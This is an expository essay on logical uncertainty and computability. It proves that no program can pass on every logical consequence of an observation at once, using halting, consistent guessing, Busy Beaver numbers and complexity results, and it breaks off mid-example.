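# Why computable belief updating about logical facts must propagate consequences gradually

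## Beliefs, logical consequences and the claim in question

When an agent with graded beliefs learns something, it has to work out what else follows, given everything it already believed. In the standard theory of rational belief, which consists of the laws of probability and Bayes' rule for learning from evidence, this takes no time or computation. But if an agent's beliefs come from a computer program and can be about computations, no program can always finish working out the consequences of an observation before the agent next states its beliefs. The argument draws on epistemology, computability theory (the study of what programs can and cannot do) and the theory of logical uncertainty, a younger field about confidence in mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

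Suppose an agent is certain that X implies Y, and gives X and Y a credence (its degree of confidence, from 0 to 100%) of 50% each. The agent then observes X, but when asked about Y, it still reports 50%. This looks like a mistake, since Y follows in one step from what the agent now knows. A programmer could easily fix it by adding a rule that raises B to 100% whenever the agent is certain of both A and "if A then B". But Y may imply Z, Z may combine with another belief to imply something else, and some consequences emerge only at the end of a proof millions of lines long. It is much less obvious that any fix could catch all of these before the agent's next report.

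### A hidden coin and a far digit of pi

The agent's uncertainty about Y is logical, which makes it different from ordinary ignorance. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone can know exactly which program the computer runs and still be unsure of its output. If the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, her uncertainty is empirical, and she has to look at the coin to resolve it. She can also be unsure when she has all the relevant information, for example because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even and she has not done the calculation. This uncertainty is logical, and thinking for longer should change her mind.

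People often hold graded opinions about logical facts, and some of these opinions are reasonable. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) considers the 10^100th digit of pi, which nobody has the computing power to find, and gives each of the ten possible values a credence of about 1/10, although the digit isn't random. Yuan also gives the example of a large number N. Before anyone has tried dividing N by anything, a reasonable credence that it is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. That credence should drop to zero once somebody notices that N ends in a 4, even though the last digit was visible from the start.

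Most practical questions involve both empirical and logical uncertainty. In the opening case, observing X removed some empirical uncertainty, and the remaining uncertainty about Y was purely logical.

### Why probability theory has no place for logical uncertainty

Yuan lists three conditions that make a set of credences coherent, that is, obedient to the laws of probability over logical sentences:

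- A trivially true sentence has credence 1.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same credence.
- For any A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Suppose A implies B. Then "A and B" is equivalent to A, so P(A and B) = P(A). By the third condition, P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A). The first term on the right is P(A), and the second cannot be negative. Therefore P(A) ≤ P(B), so a coherent reasoner cannot be more confident in a sentence than in something it implies.

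Garrabrant and colleagues apply this requirement to mathematics, where it rules out sensible credences. Take the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If it is true, a long but routine calculation proves it, and a sentence with a proof follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent reasoner must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which means credence 1. If the sentence is false, the same calculation proves its negation, and the credence must be 0. The sensible credence, about 1/10, is incoherent in both cases. The same reasoning applies to every theorem, however hard it is to prove. A coherent reasoner who accepted the usual axioms of mathematics would have been certain of Fermat's Last Theorem when Fermat wrote it down in 1637, more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it.

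"Implies" here means that a proof exists. A model of the axioms is a structure in which they all hold. Yuan cites a theorem, which he believes is due to Haim Gaifman, that credences are coherent and give the axioms credence 1 exactly when they come from spreading probability over these models. The credence in a sentence is then the probability that it holds in a randomly drawn model. A provable sentence holds in every model, so its credence is 1. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute holds in some models and fails in others, so its credence can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Coherence therefore allows doubt only about sentences that the axioms cannot settle, whereas working mathematicians are mostly in doubt about sentences that the axioms do prove or refute.

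Logical omniscience is full confidence in every logical truth and in every consequence of one's beliefs. The abstract of *Belief and Incompleteness*, from the research institute SRI, illustrates how odd this assumption is with two artificial agents about to play chess. One learns that the other knows the rules. It reasons that because chess is a finite game, the rules settle whether White can force a win, so the other agent must know whether White can. The other agent reflects and agrees, and they call off the game. But neither has any idea who would win, and no foreseeable computer could search the whole game tree. Their mistake was to assume that whoever believes something also believes everything that follows from it.

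Garrabrant and colleagues trace the complaint against probability theory back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1950, Good wrote that it was natural to bet at about 1 in 10 that the millionth digit of pi is a 7, but admitted that under his own theory he had to reject this judgment. He proposed a weaker axiom, under which two equivalent sentences need equal credences only once the reasoner has seen that they are equivalent. The axiom doesn't specify what the credences should be before then. In 1967, Leonard Savage raised the problem of cost. Someone who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Good and Savage were thinking of reasoners short of time or money, but the claim about programs holds even for a reasoner with unlimited amounts of both.

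### Programs, proofs and the halting problem

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgment or chance. Given an input, it either stops after some number of steps and produces an output, or runs forever. Computability theory ignores practical limits, so a program that stops may use any finite amount of time and memory.

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. Peano arithmetic, the usual example, is about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms cover counting, addition, multiplication and the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program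 can do it. A program can also generate all possible proofs, shortest first, and will eventually reach a proof of any sentence that has one. If a sentence has no proof, the search may never end, and someone watching cannot in general tell whether it will succeed.

Peano arithmetic is about numbers, but its language can also describe computations, because we can encode a program and each stage of its run as numbers. For every program, there is an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when the program stops. It can be hard to tell whether such a sentence is true. For example, a simple program can go through the even numbers above 2 and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody knows whether it is.

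The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Alan Turing's 1936 work established that no program can do this. To see why, suppose there were a program H that always stops and, given the text of a program p and an input x, correctly outputs "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if p runs forever. We could then use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text. D then loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". Consider what happens when D is given its own text as input. If D stops, H must have output "yes", so D loops forever. If D runs forever, H must have output "no", so D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

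No one program can correctly determine for every program whether it halts, but this does not make the answer for a particular program unknowable. For any given program, either a one-line program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. The agent with its X and Y is in a similar position, since any one missed consequence is easy to repair.

If a program halts, its run is finite, and writing out the run step by step amounts to a proof in Peano arithmetic that it halts. If the program never halts, there is no such proof, assuming Peano arithmetic has no false theorems of this kind. A program that could decide which sentences are provable in Peano arithmetic would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

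### What "at once" means

An updater is a program that takes the observations so far and a sentence as input, always halts, and returns a credence in that sentence. The halting requirement excludes a program that searches for a proof and returns nothing until it finds one. Such a program would leave its agent without a credence in many sentences, and an agent that has to act or bet needs one.

A sentence is a logical consequence of the agent's observations if it is provable from those observations together with a fixed background theory, such as Peano arithmetic plus some axioms about the agent's surroundings. An updater has at-once propagation if the first credences it reports after an observation are 1 for every logical consequence of the observations so far and 0 for every sentence whose negation is a consequence.

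Propagation is "at once" if the updater's first report after an observation is already right, however long that report takes. Suppose an agent's whole language consists of 40 yes-or-no sentences and their combinations. After each observation, its updater could go through all 2^40 combinations of truth values, about 1.1 trillion, rule out those that conflict with what the agent knows, and only then report. This might take hours, but the updater would still have at-once propagation because its first report would be right. An updater that reported 50% for Y within a millisecond and raised it to 100% a moment later would not have at-once propagation. Faster hardware therefore doesn't affect whether at-once propagation is possible.

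Gradual propagation is a weaker requirement. The agent issues a sequence of reports after an observation, and each consequence must be reflected in some later report, but no single report has to reflect them all. In the opening case, the agent might assign Y a probability of 50% in the first report and 100% in the ninth.

Alex Flint stated the claim in "Logical Induction for Software Engineers", a tutorial posted to the forum LessWrong in 2022. He wrote that any computable method of updating "must propagate logical consequences step-by-step rather than all-at-once". He reasoned that an agent's model of the world might make knowing all the consequences of an observation equivalent to knowing something uncomputable, such as whether certain programs halt. The tutorial explains logical induction, a method developed by Garrabrant and colleagues in which a program assigns credences to mathematical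 sentences. Flint regards the method's uncertainty about logical facts as a by-product of its being computable.

Flint's reason is about what can happen "in general". He needs that qualification because at-once propagation is possible, though slow, for the agent with 40 sentences, whose language is too poor to describe arbitrary computations. His reason also needs a further step, because the halting problem is about yes-or-no answers and an updater can return 50%. A more serious problem is that "must" is a little too strong. An agent that reports 50% for Y forever propagates consequences neither at once nor step by step, and the impossibility of at-once propagation does not imply that it will improve. Flint's conclusion holds for agents whose beliefs eventually catch up with the consequences of what they observe, but showing that a program can produce such beliefs requires a separate argument.

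## Why no program can pass on every consequence at once

Suppose an agent can see a dial that shows a whole number, and has to report a credence about a lamp in another room. We number all programs in a list, so every reading picks out a program. The agent's background theory consists of Peano arithmetic and a few axioms that connect the lamp to the program whose number is on the dial. Once the agent has read the dial, what follows about the lamp depends on what that program does when it runs.

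### A lamp that lights if a program halts

The simplest such axiom is that the lamp lights if and only if program n halts. It seems to turn Flint's remark about the halting problem into a short proof. Suppose some updater has at-once propagation. To find out whether program n halts, we give the updater the observation "the dial reads n" and check its credence in "the lamp is lit". If program n halts, Peano arithmetic proves that it does, so "lit" follows from the observation and the credence must be 1. If program n never halts, the lamp stays dark, so the credence must be 0. The updater would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

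The step about programs that never halt is a mistake. At-once propagation requires a credence of 0 only if the agent's theory and observation together prove that the lamp is dark, and a program can run forever without the theory proving that it does. For example, Scott Aaronson's *What Alan T. did for his PhD* describes a program that searches through all the proofs of a theory and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If the theory is consistent, the program never halts. But to prove this, the theory would have to prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

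Suppose the program searches the proofs of Peano arithmetic and the dial is set to its number. The lamp axioms add nothing new about numbers, so the agent's theory cannot prove that this program runs forever. The observation then implies neither "lit" nor "dark", so an updater that propagates consequences at once may return any credence, including 1. We therefore cannot tell from a credence of 1 whether program n halts or the updater has returned a confident wrong answer that no proof will ever contradict.

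### Two repairs

We can close this gap by requiring the updater to return credence 1 for the consequences of what the agent has observed and for nothing else. Then its credence in "lit" is 1 exactly when "lit" follows from the observation. As long as the theory has no false theorems about which programs halt, this happens exactly when program n halts. The updater would then solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

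The extra requirement is reasonable in itself. Garrabrant and colleagues include a version of it among the properties they want in a reasoner about logical facts. They say it should have no extreme beliefs about mathematics without a proof. They trace the idea to Rudolf Carnap and connect it to Cromwell's law, the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the advice to reserve credences of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically true or false. This matters because Bayes' rule can never move a credence away from 0 or 1, so an agent that guesses with full certainty can never correct the guess.

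Still, this repair gives a weaker result than we would like. It leaves open whether an overconfident updater could pass on every consequence at once. It also depends on the difference between a credence of exactly 1 and one of 0.999, but an agent whose credence in every consequence immediately rose to 0.999 would be nearly as well off as one whose credence rose to 1.

The second repair changes the lamp instead of the updater. The lamp now turns green if program n outputs 0 and red if program n outputs 1, and it is never both colours. If program n runs forever, the axioms don't determine the colour, and the updater may return any credence in "green". If program n outputs 0, "green" follows from the observation, and an updater with at-once propagation must return 1. If program n outputs 1, "green" is refutable, and the updater must return 0. Checking whether the credence exceeds 1/2 would therefore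 give an always-halting program that returns "yes" for every program that outputs 0 and "no" for every program that outputs 1. Two disjoint sets are computably inseparable if no always-halting program can sort them in this way. So it is enough to prove that the programs that output 0 and the programs that output 1 are computably inseparable.

Aaronson, in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, calls this sorting task the Consistent Guessing Problem. Given a machine that may accept, reject or run forever, a program that solves the problem must accept if the machine accepts and reject if it rejects. If the machine runs forever, the program can do either, but it must still halt. No program can do this for every machine. Aaronson's argument for this is essentially the same as one in a 1967 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene.

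Aaronson used the consistent guessing problem to strengthen a popular proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. That proof uses the halting problem, and it shows only that no theory able to describe programs can settle every sentence without proving any falsehoods. A theory can be consistent and still prove falsehoods, for example that some program halts when it actually runs forever. With consistent guessing in place of halting, the proof shows that no theory able to describe programs can both be consistent and settle every sentence, which J. Barkley Rosser first proved in 1936.

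Questioning an updater with at-once propagation more cleverly would not give a general method for telling which programs halt. To see why, suppose we had a device that solved the Consistent Guessing Problem, though no program does. We could use it to get at-once propagation for any observation and any sentence. We would write a program that searches for a proof or a refutation of the sentence from the observation, and outputs 0 if it finds a proof and 1 if it finds a refutation. We would then have the device guess the output, and report 1 if the guess is 0 and 0 if the guess is 1. A general method for solving the halting problem with such an updater would therefore also work with any consistent guesser. But Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, proves that no program can solve the halting problem by consulting a consistent guesser,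 if the method has to work for every such guesser. Flint's conclusion is correct, but its proof has to use a problem easier than the halting problem.

### A program that does the opposite of its forecast

Let U be any updater. We use it to write a program d, which works as follows:

1. Compute d, the program's own number.
2. Run U on the observation "the dial reads d" and the sentence "the lamp is green". Let c be the credence that U returns.
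3. If c is greater than 1/2, output 1. Otherwise, output 0.

Step 1 can look circular, since the number of a program depends on its whole text, including the part that computes the number. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can always compute its own number, and in this case the construction is short. For any program x that expects an input, let s(x) be the number of the program that runs x with the number x itself as its input. A program can compute s(x) by writing the number x into the text of program x where the input would go. Now let e be a program that expects an input x, computes s(x), runs U on "the dial reads s(x)" and "the lamp is green", and then outputs 1 if the result is greater than 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Let d be s(e). By the definition of s, program d runs e on the input e, so it computes s(e), which is d, and then carries out steps 2 and 3. The construction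 isn't circular, because U is written first without mentioning d, and d contains a copy of it.

Since U always halts, c exists and program d halts too. There are two cases.

Suppose c is greater than 1/2. Then program d outputs 1, and because its run is finite, the background theory proves that it does. Together with the observation that the dial reads d, this implies that the lamp is red and therefore not green. At-once propagation then requires c to be 0, which contradicts the assumption that c is greater than 1/2.

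Suppose instead that c is at most 1/2. Then program d outputs 0, the background theory proves this, and the observation implies that the lamp is green. At-once propagation therefore requires c to be 1, which contradicts the assumption.

So U does not have at-once propagation. Since U could be any updater, none has it.

Suppose U is a sensible updater that runs the program on the dial for up to a million steps. If the program outputs 0 or 1 within that limit, U returns the right credence in "green". Otherwise it returns 1/2. When the dial reads d, U cannot finish running program d, because d runs all of U and then a few more steps. U therefore stops after a million steps and returns 1/2. Program d then outputs 0 almost immediately, and the lamp is green. Raising the limit to a billion steps changes U, and so changes d, which now takes more than a billion steps. If we remove the limit altogether,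 U runs d, which runs a copy of U, which runs d, and so on. U then never returns a credence, which an updater must always do.

Anyone can find the colour of the lamp in this example by running program d to the end, and a programmer could add a line to U that returns the right credence whenever the dial reads d. But the corrected updater is a new program, and the same construction gives another program that defeats it. Each updater must go wrong on infinitely many dial readings. If it went wrong on only finitely many, we could add a table of correct answers for those and get an updater that was always right about the lamp, which the proof rules out. The proof doesn't show how common such programs are, or whether an agent would ever meet one that nobody had built to defeat it.

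### What the proof assumes

However long U takes over each credence, the proof needs the following:

- **The updater always halts.** Otherwise U could simply run program n and wait for the output.
- **The background theory proves the output of every program that halts.** Peano arithmetic does this, and so do much weaker theories of arithmetic, since checking a finite run doesn't require induction. The agent whose language had only 40 sentences escapes the proof at this point.
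- **The theory is consistent with the observation.** The two cases above never use this. But an inconsistent theory would both prove and refute "green", so at-once propagation would require a credence of 1 and of 0 in the same sentence, and nothing could meet that requirement, computable or not. With a consistent theory, the required credences do exist as a mathematical function, for example the one that gives 1 to every consequence, 0 to everything refutable and 1/2 to the rest. What is missing is a program that computes them.
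- **The updater respects proofs and refutations.** It has to return 1 for "green" when "green" follows and 0 when "green" is refutable. Beyond that, its credences need not add up, and it need not use Bayes' rule or start from any prior credences.

The last of these is the natural one to relax, since it asks for perfect accuracy.

### Approximate answers don't help

Suppose we allow errors up to ε. The updater must then return at least 1 − ε for every consequence and at most ε for every refutable sentence. If ε is 0.1, for example, it must return at least 90% for a consequence.

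Program d also defeats this updater for any ε less than 1/2, even one that allows an error of 49 percentage points. If c is greater than 1/2, the lamp is red, so c should be at most ε, which is less than 1/2. If c is at most 1/2, the lamp is green, so c should be at least 1 − ε, which is greater than 1/2.

The requirement becomes trivial at ε = 1/2, because an updater that returns 1/2 for everything is never off by more than 1/2. The limit is therefore sharp. No updater has a smaller worst-case error on the lamp than one that ignores the dial and always returns 1/2, though a good updater will be far more accurate on most of the programs that people actually write.

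The updater's credences may be computable real numbers that it cannot write down exactly as fractions. A program can approximate a computable real number to any accuracy, but no program can always tell whether such a number is greater than 1/2 or exactly equal to it. Program d avoids this comparison by computing c to within 1/8 and outputting 1 if the approximation is greater than 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If d outputs 1, c is greater than 3/8 although the lamp is red, and if d outputs 0, c is at most 5/8 although the lamp is green. Either result contradicts exact at-once propagation. If the updater's credences can be off by up to ε, d needs an approximation with an error smaller than 1/2 − ε.

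An updater might also toss coins, which would stop program d from predicting its report. But if the updater halts however the coins fall, the number of tosses it can need for a given observation and sentence has a limit, so d can try every possible sequence of tosses and compute the updater's average credence in "green". Program d outputs 1 if the average is greater than 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the average credence is off by at least 1/2.

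### No computable coherent prior

"Program n outputs 0" is a sentence of arithmetic. Peano arithmetic proves it if program n outputs 0 and refutes it if program n outputs 1. Suppose a program could compute a coherent assignment of credences to all sentences of arithmetic, with credence 1 for every theorem of Peano arithmetic. Then we could write a program d that computes the credence in "program d outputs 0" and outputs 1 if this credence is greater than 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If d outputs 1, Peano arithmetic refutes the sentence, so its credence must be 0, but d outputs 1 only when the credence is greater than 1/2. If d outputs 0, Peano arithmetic proves the sentence, so its credence must be 1, but d outputs 0 only when the credence is at most 1/2. Both cases are contradictory, so no program can compute such an assignment, even for an agent that has not observed anything.

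*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) states the same conclusion. It points out that a coherent assignment must give credence 1 to the correct output of every computation that halts, and it describes such an assignment as the state of a reasoner who has been able to think forever. A program could meet just that requirement by giving every sentence credence 1. The contradiction arises because it must also give credence 0 to the wrong outputs.

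Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, reach the result by a different route, using a coherent assignment to build a completion of Peano arithmetic, which is a consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic and proves or refutes every sentence. The procedure takes the sentences one at a time and keeps either the sentence or its negation, so that all the sentences kept so far have positive credence when taken together. The credences of the two options, each taken together with the sentences already kept, add up to the credence of those sentences, which is positive, so at least one option works. A program can find one by approximating both credences more and more closely until one is clearly above 0. A computable coherent assignment would therefore give a computable completion. But as *Randomness below complete theories of arithmetic* (2022) notes, Gödel's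 incompleteness results imply that no program can consistently assign a truth value to every arithmetical sentence.

This proof, unlike the argument with program d, uses the rule that credences in exclusive sentences add up, but the two are closely related. *The complexity of completions in partial combinatory algebra* (2023) cites a theorem of Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare that being able to compute some completion of Peano arithmetic is equivalent to being able to separate two sets that are computably inseparable in a strong sense. A standard example is the set of programs that output 0 and the set of programs that output 1.

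In their conclusion, Mercier and colleagues offer a quicker explanation, that a probability function that gives 1 to all theorems must have some way to determine which sentences are theorems. This repeats the mistake from the first version of the lamp. A coherent assignment may also give credence 1 to sentences that are not theorems, so we can't necessarily tell from its values which sentences are theorems. Their formal proof doesn't depend on this explanation.

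Many accounts of probability over logical sentences include a condition named after Gaifman. It requires the credence in "some number has property F" to be the limit, as k grows, of the credence in "one of the numbers from 0 to k has property F". In the lamp example, the lamp lights if program n halts, which means that it halts within some number of steps. If the program never halts, then for each k the theory refutes "program n halts within k steps", so each of these sentences has credence 0. The limit of these credences is also 0, so the credence in "program n halts" must be 0 even if the theory cannot prove that the program runs forever. This closes the gap in the halting argument, but Mercier and colleagues show that a coherent assignment satisfying Gaifman's condition must give credence 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski's,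 no formula of arithmetic can even define such an assignment. Without the condition, there are coherent assignments that a program can approach in the limit, though it still cannot compute them.

For an agent that learns by Bayes' rule, this places the difficulty in the prior, the credences the agent starts with, rather than in conditioning, the step that updates them. After the agent reads the dial, its new credence in "green" is its prior credence in "the dial reads n and the lamp is green" divided by its prior credence in "the dial reads n". Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, show that conditioning is computable when the observation comes from a discrete list, each item on the list has positive probability, and the probabilities involved are computable. In outline, a program approximates the divisor until it finds a positive number that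 the divisor exceeds. It can then work out how accurately it must approximate both credences to get the ratio to any desired accuracy.

Suppose the agent gives "the dial reads n" a prior credence of 1/2^(n+1), which is 1/2 for 0, 1/4 for 1, 1/8 for 2 and so on. These credences are positive and easy to compute. For a coherent agent, the credence in "the dial reads n and the lamp is green" must also be 1/2^(n+1) if program n outputs 0, and 0 if program n outputs 1. If a program could compute these joint credences, the agent could pass on every consequence of a reading at once with a single division. No program can compute them, so the obstacle is in the prior. Before looking at the dial, a coherent agent would already be certain of "if the dial reads n, the lamp is green" for every program n that outputs 0. The reading only determines which of these conditionals the agent needs. An agent that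 runs on a program still has infinitely many of them to work out when the reading arrives.

This diagnosis assumes that the dial shows whole numbers. An exact reading of a continuous quantity typically has probability 0, so the usual formula for conditional probability would divide by zero. Ackerman and colleagues construct a computable joint distribution for which conditioning on such a reading would solve the halting problem. The obstacle in that case is conditioning, since the prior is computable. They also show that conditioning becomes computable again if the measurement contains independent random noise with a computable, bounded density.

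## Why the result is delay, and why no deadline can be promised

The impossibility of at-once propagation doesn't tell us what an agent will do instead. Propagating consequences gradually is one option, but there are others.

### Other ways to stay computable

An agent can use a poorer language. The proof with program d needs a theory that can describe every program. Some theories cannot do this and are decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether the theory proves any given sentence. The agent with 40 yes-or-no sentences has such a theory, but a decidable theory can also cover infinitely many objects. Presburger arithmetic describes the whole numbers with addition but not multiplication, and Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that it is decidable. The theory of real closed fields describes the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order, and Alfred Tarski found a decision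 procedure for it.

Suppose an agent measures a length x and observes that x > 3. To find out whether x² > 9 follows, it applies Tarski's procedure to the sentence "for every real number x, if x > 3 then x² > 9". This works for any observation and any question in the language, so the agent can propagate consequences at once. The real numbers are easier to handle than the whole numbers because the language has no formula that picks out the whole numbers among the reals, and without them it cannot encode the run of an arbitrary program. To propagate consequences at once, the agent gives up having beliefs about what programs do in general.

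An agent with a richer language can stay ignorant of some consequences forever. For example, the beliefs of the updater with the million-step limit will never reflect an output that comes at step 1,000,001. The claim that an agent ought to do better is about good reasoning, and computability theory doesn't establish it.

The agent can also report nothing about a sentence until it finds a proof or a refutation. If the theory and the observations are consistent, the agent eventually gives the right answer for every sentence they settle, and it never has to revise that answer. It never gives an answer for the other sentences, and in general it cannot tell which ones these are.

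If the agent's language can describe all programs, every report arrives, and every consequence is reflected in some report and all later ones, then consequences must propagate gradually. For any fixed k, a program that always halts produces report k, so the proof about the first report also applies to report k. For example, for infinitely many dial readings, the millionth report is still wrong about the lamp. Even after a single observation, each report is wrong about infinitely many sentences of the form "program n outputs 0", so no report reflects every consequence, although the agent eventually reaches each one.

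### An updater that lists proofs

A simple updater can meet these demands together. For report number n, it writes out every string of up to n symbols and keeps those that are valid proofs from the background theory and the observations so far. It assigns a sentence credence 1 if one of these proofs ends with the sentence, 0 if one ends with its negation, and 1/2 otherwise. It has only finitely many strings to check, so it finishes every report. If the shortest proof of a sentence has 5,000 symbols, the sentence has credence 1 from report 5,000 onwards. New observations add premises without invalidating old proofs, so the credence stays at 1, provided that the theory and observations are consistent.

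In the opening case, Y has a very short proof once the agent has observed X, so the agent's credence in Y soon rises from 1/2 to 1. If Y implies Z, the proof of Z is a little longer, so the credence in Z rises some reports later. The updater also eventually learns the colour of the lamp controlled by program d. We build d to contradict one particular report, and its output is fixed once it has computed that report. Writing out d's run therefore gives a proof of the lamp's colour, which some later report will take into account.

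This updater is impractical because it searches through strings for proofs, and an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of length 100. Its credences are also poor until it finds a proof. For example, it gives credence 1/2 to each of the ten possible values of a far digit of pi, so these credences sum to 5 instead of 1. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a similar requirement from Abram Demski, that stage n give credence 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. They object that the credence in a theorem can be arbitrary until its proof is found. Logical induction gives much better credences before then, but listing proofs is enough to show that gradual propagation is possible.

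### Credences that settle without notice

An assignment of credences is computable in the limit if some program produces, for each sentence, a sequence of values that converges to its assigned credence. The program doesn't have to indicate when a value is close to final. The halting problem, for example, is computable in the limit. A program can simulate the given program, answering "runs forever" until the simulation halts and "halts" from then on. It changes its answer at most once and is eventually right in every case. But someone who reads "runs forever" after a billion steps cannot tell from that answer whether it will change.

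Credences from the proof-listing updater also change at most once. A credence of 0 or 1 is final, but a credence of 1/2 may still change. In the limit, every consequence of the theory has credence 1, every refutable sentence has 0, and all other sentences have 1/2. These limiting credences aren't coherent. Suppose the theory leaves all four combinations of A and B open. Then "A and B", "A and not B", and A each have credence 1/2, although the credences of the first two should add up to the credence of A.

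A program can approach a coherent assignment in the limit, even though it can never compute one. Garrabrant and colleagues describe such an assignment, a variant of one by Demski. The procedure starts with the axioms of the theory, picks a program at random by tossing coins, and reads its output as a list of sentences. It adds the list if the list is consistent with everything accepted so far, discards it otherwise, and repeats forever. With probability 1, this produces a consistent theory that settles every sentence. The credence in a sentence is the probability that the theory includes it.

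No program can carry out this process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a list of sentences is consistent. A program can search for contradictions, though, and at stage n the approximation searches proofs of up to 2^n symbols. A list that passes at one stage may fail at the next, when a longer search finds a contradiction. Removing that list can let in others it had blocked, so a credence can rise and fall many times before it settles.

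### Why there is no deadline

No program can compute in advance how long to wait. Suppose there were such a deadline program. Given the observations and a sentence, it would always halt and return a number t such that, from report t onwards, the sentence has credence 1 if it is a consequence and 0 if it is refutable. We could then write a new updater that computes t, runs the original updater up to report t, and returns only that report. The new updater would always halt, and its first report would be right about every consequence. It would therefore have at-once propagation, which is impossible.

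The argument doesn't depend on how a method produces its reports, so a cleverer method than listing proofs has no computable deadline either. The argument also rules out a computable deadline by which every credence is within ε of the right value, for any ε less than 1/2.

Each consequence still has a definite waiting time. For the proof-listing updater, it is the length of the consequence's shortest proof. No program can compute an upper bound on this length for every consequence, but we can often find one for a particular class of sentences. If a program is known to stop within t steps, we can use t to calculate an upper bound on the length of the shortest proof of its output. This is why sentences about particular digits of pi have deadlines.

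*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes Demski's prior as computable only in the limit, whereas the approximation to the Eisenstat prior is nearly done by a particular time. The argument above implies that a prior for which such a time is computable cannot give credence 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence.

The lack of a deadline also causes trouble for betting. Someone who bets that a program runs forever can lose on any day, but there may be no day on which anyone can declare the bet won. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, point out that prediction markets suit claims whose truth will be known by a fixed time. They argue that markets on other claims often end up predicting whether someone will prove the claim rather than whether it is true.

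### The Busy Beaver numbers

The Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, show how hard waiting times can be to bound. They are defined using Turing machines, simple devices that read and write symbols on an endless tape and switch between a fixed number of internal states. There are finitely many machines with n states and two symbols, so those that halt when started on a tape of zeros have a maximum running time. S(n) is that maximum, counted in steps.

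If we knew S(n), or any upper bound on it, we could decide whether any n-state machine halts by running it for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never halt. No computable function can therefore be at least as large as S(n) for every n. Every computable function must fall below S(n) for infinitely many n, since a table could correct finitely many shortfalls.

S(4) is only 107. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that S(5) is 47,176,870, the first new value in over 40 years. Their proof, written in the proof-checking program Coq, determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts. Running the machines would not have been enough, because no finite run shows that a machine will go on forever.

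Suppose now that the dial shows the number of a five-state machine and the lamp lights if that machine halts. An agent that knows S(5) has a deadline of 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer can run quickly. If the machine hasn't halted by then, it never will, and the lamp stays dark. Nobody knows S(6), and its known lower bound is far too large to write out in decimal digits.

Mathematicians may find more of these values, but any one theory that proves nothing false about S can prove only finitely many of them. Suppose such a theory proved the value of S(n) for infinitely many n. A program could then find an upper bound on S(m) by listing the theory's proofs until it found one that gave S(n) for some n of at least m. Since S never decreases, this value would be at least S(m). The program would thus compute an upper bound on S(m) for every m, which is impossible.

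### When the theory is decidable, the delay comes from cost

In a decidable theory, an agent can always wait until it has worked out every answer it needs, but the wait may be too long. Suppose the agent's language consists of basic true-or-false sentences and the sentences built from them with "and", "or" and "not". If the agent checks a billion combinations of truth values per second, checking them all takes about 18 minutes for 40 basic sentences and about 38 million years for 80.

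Cleverer methods do far better on many problems, but nobody knows one that is fast on all of them. A sentence fails to follow from an observation if some combination of truth values makes the observation true and the sentence false. Such a combination is easy to check once found, but it may be hard to find. Deciding whether a sentence follows is coNP-complete, so a method whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length would also give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that no such method exists. This is the conjecture that P is not equal to NP, which is unproven. If they are right, an agent that must always answer quickly cannot pass on every consequence at once, even in this simple language.

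Approximate answers don't remove the difficulty either. A Bayesian network is a compact description of how the probabilities of many variables depend on one another. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating these probabilities can be NP-hard too.

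A small example shows why. Let F be a formula with n yes-or-no variables, each set by a fair coin toss. Then toss one more coin, the deciding coin. If it lands heads, a device beeps when F is true. If it lands tails, the device beeps only when all n coins and seven extra coins have landed heads. An agent hears a beep and wants to know the probability that the deciding coin landed heads.

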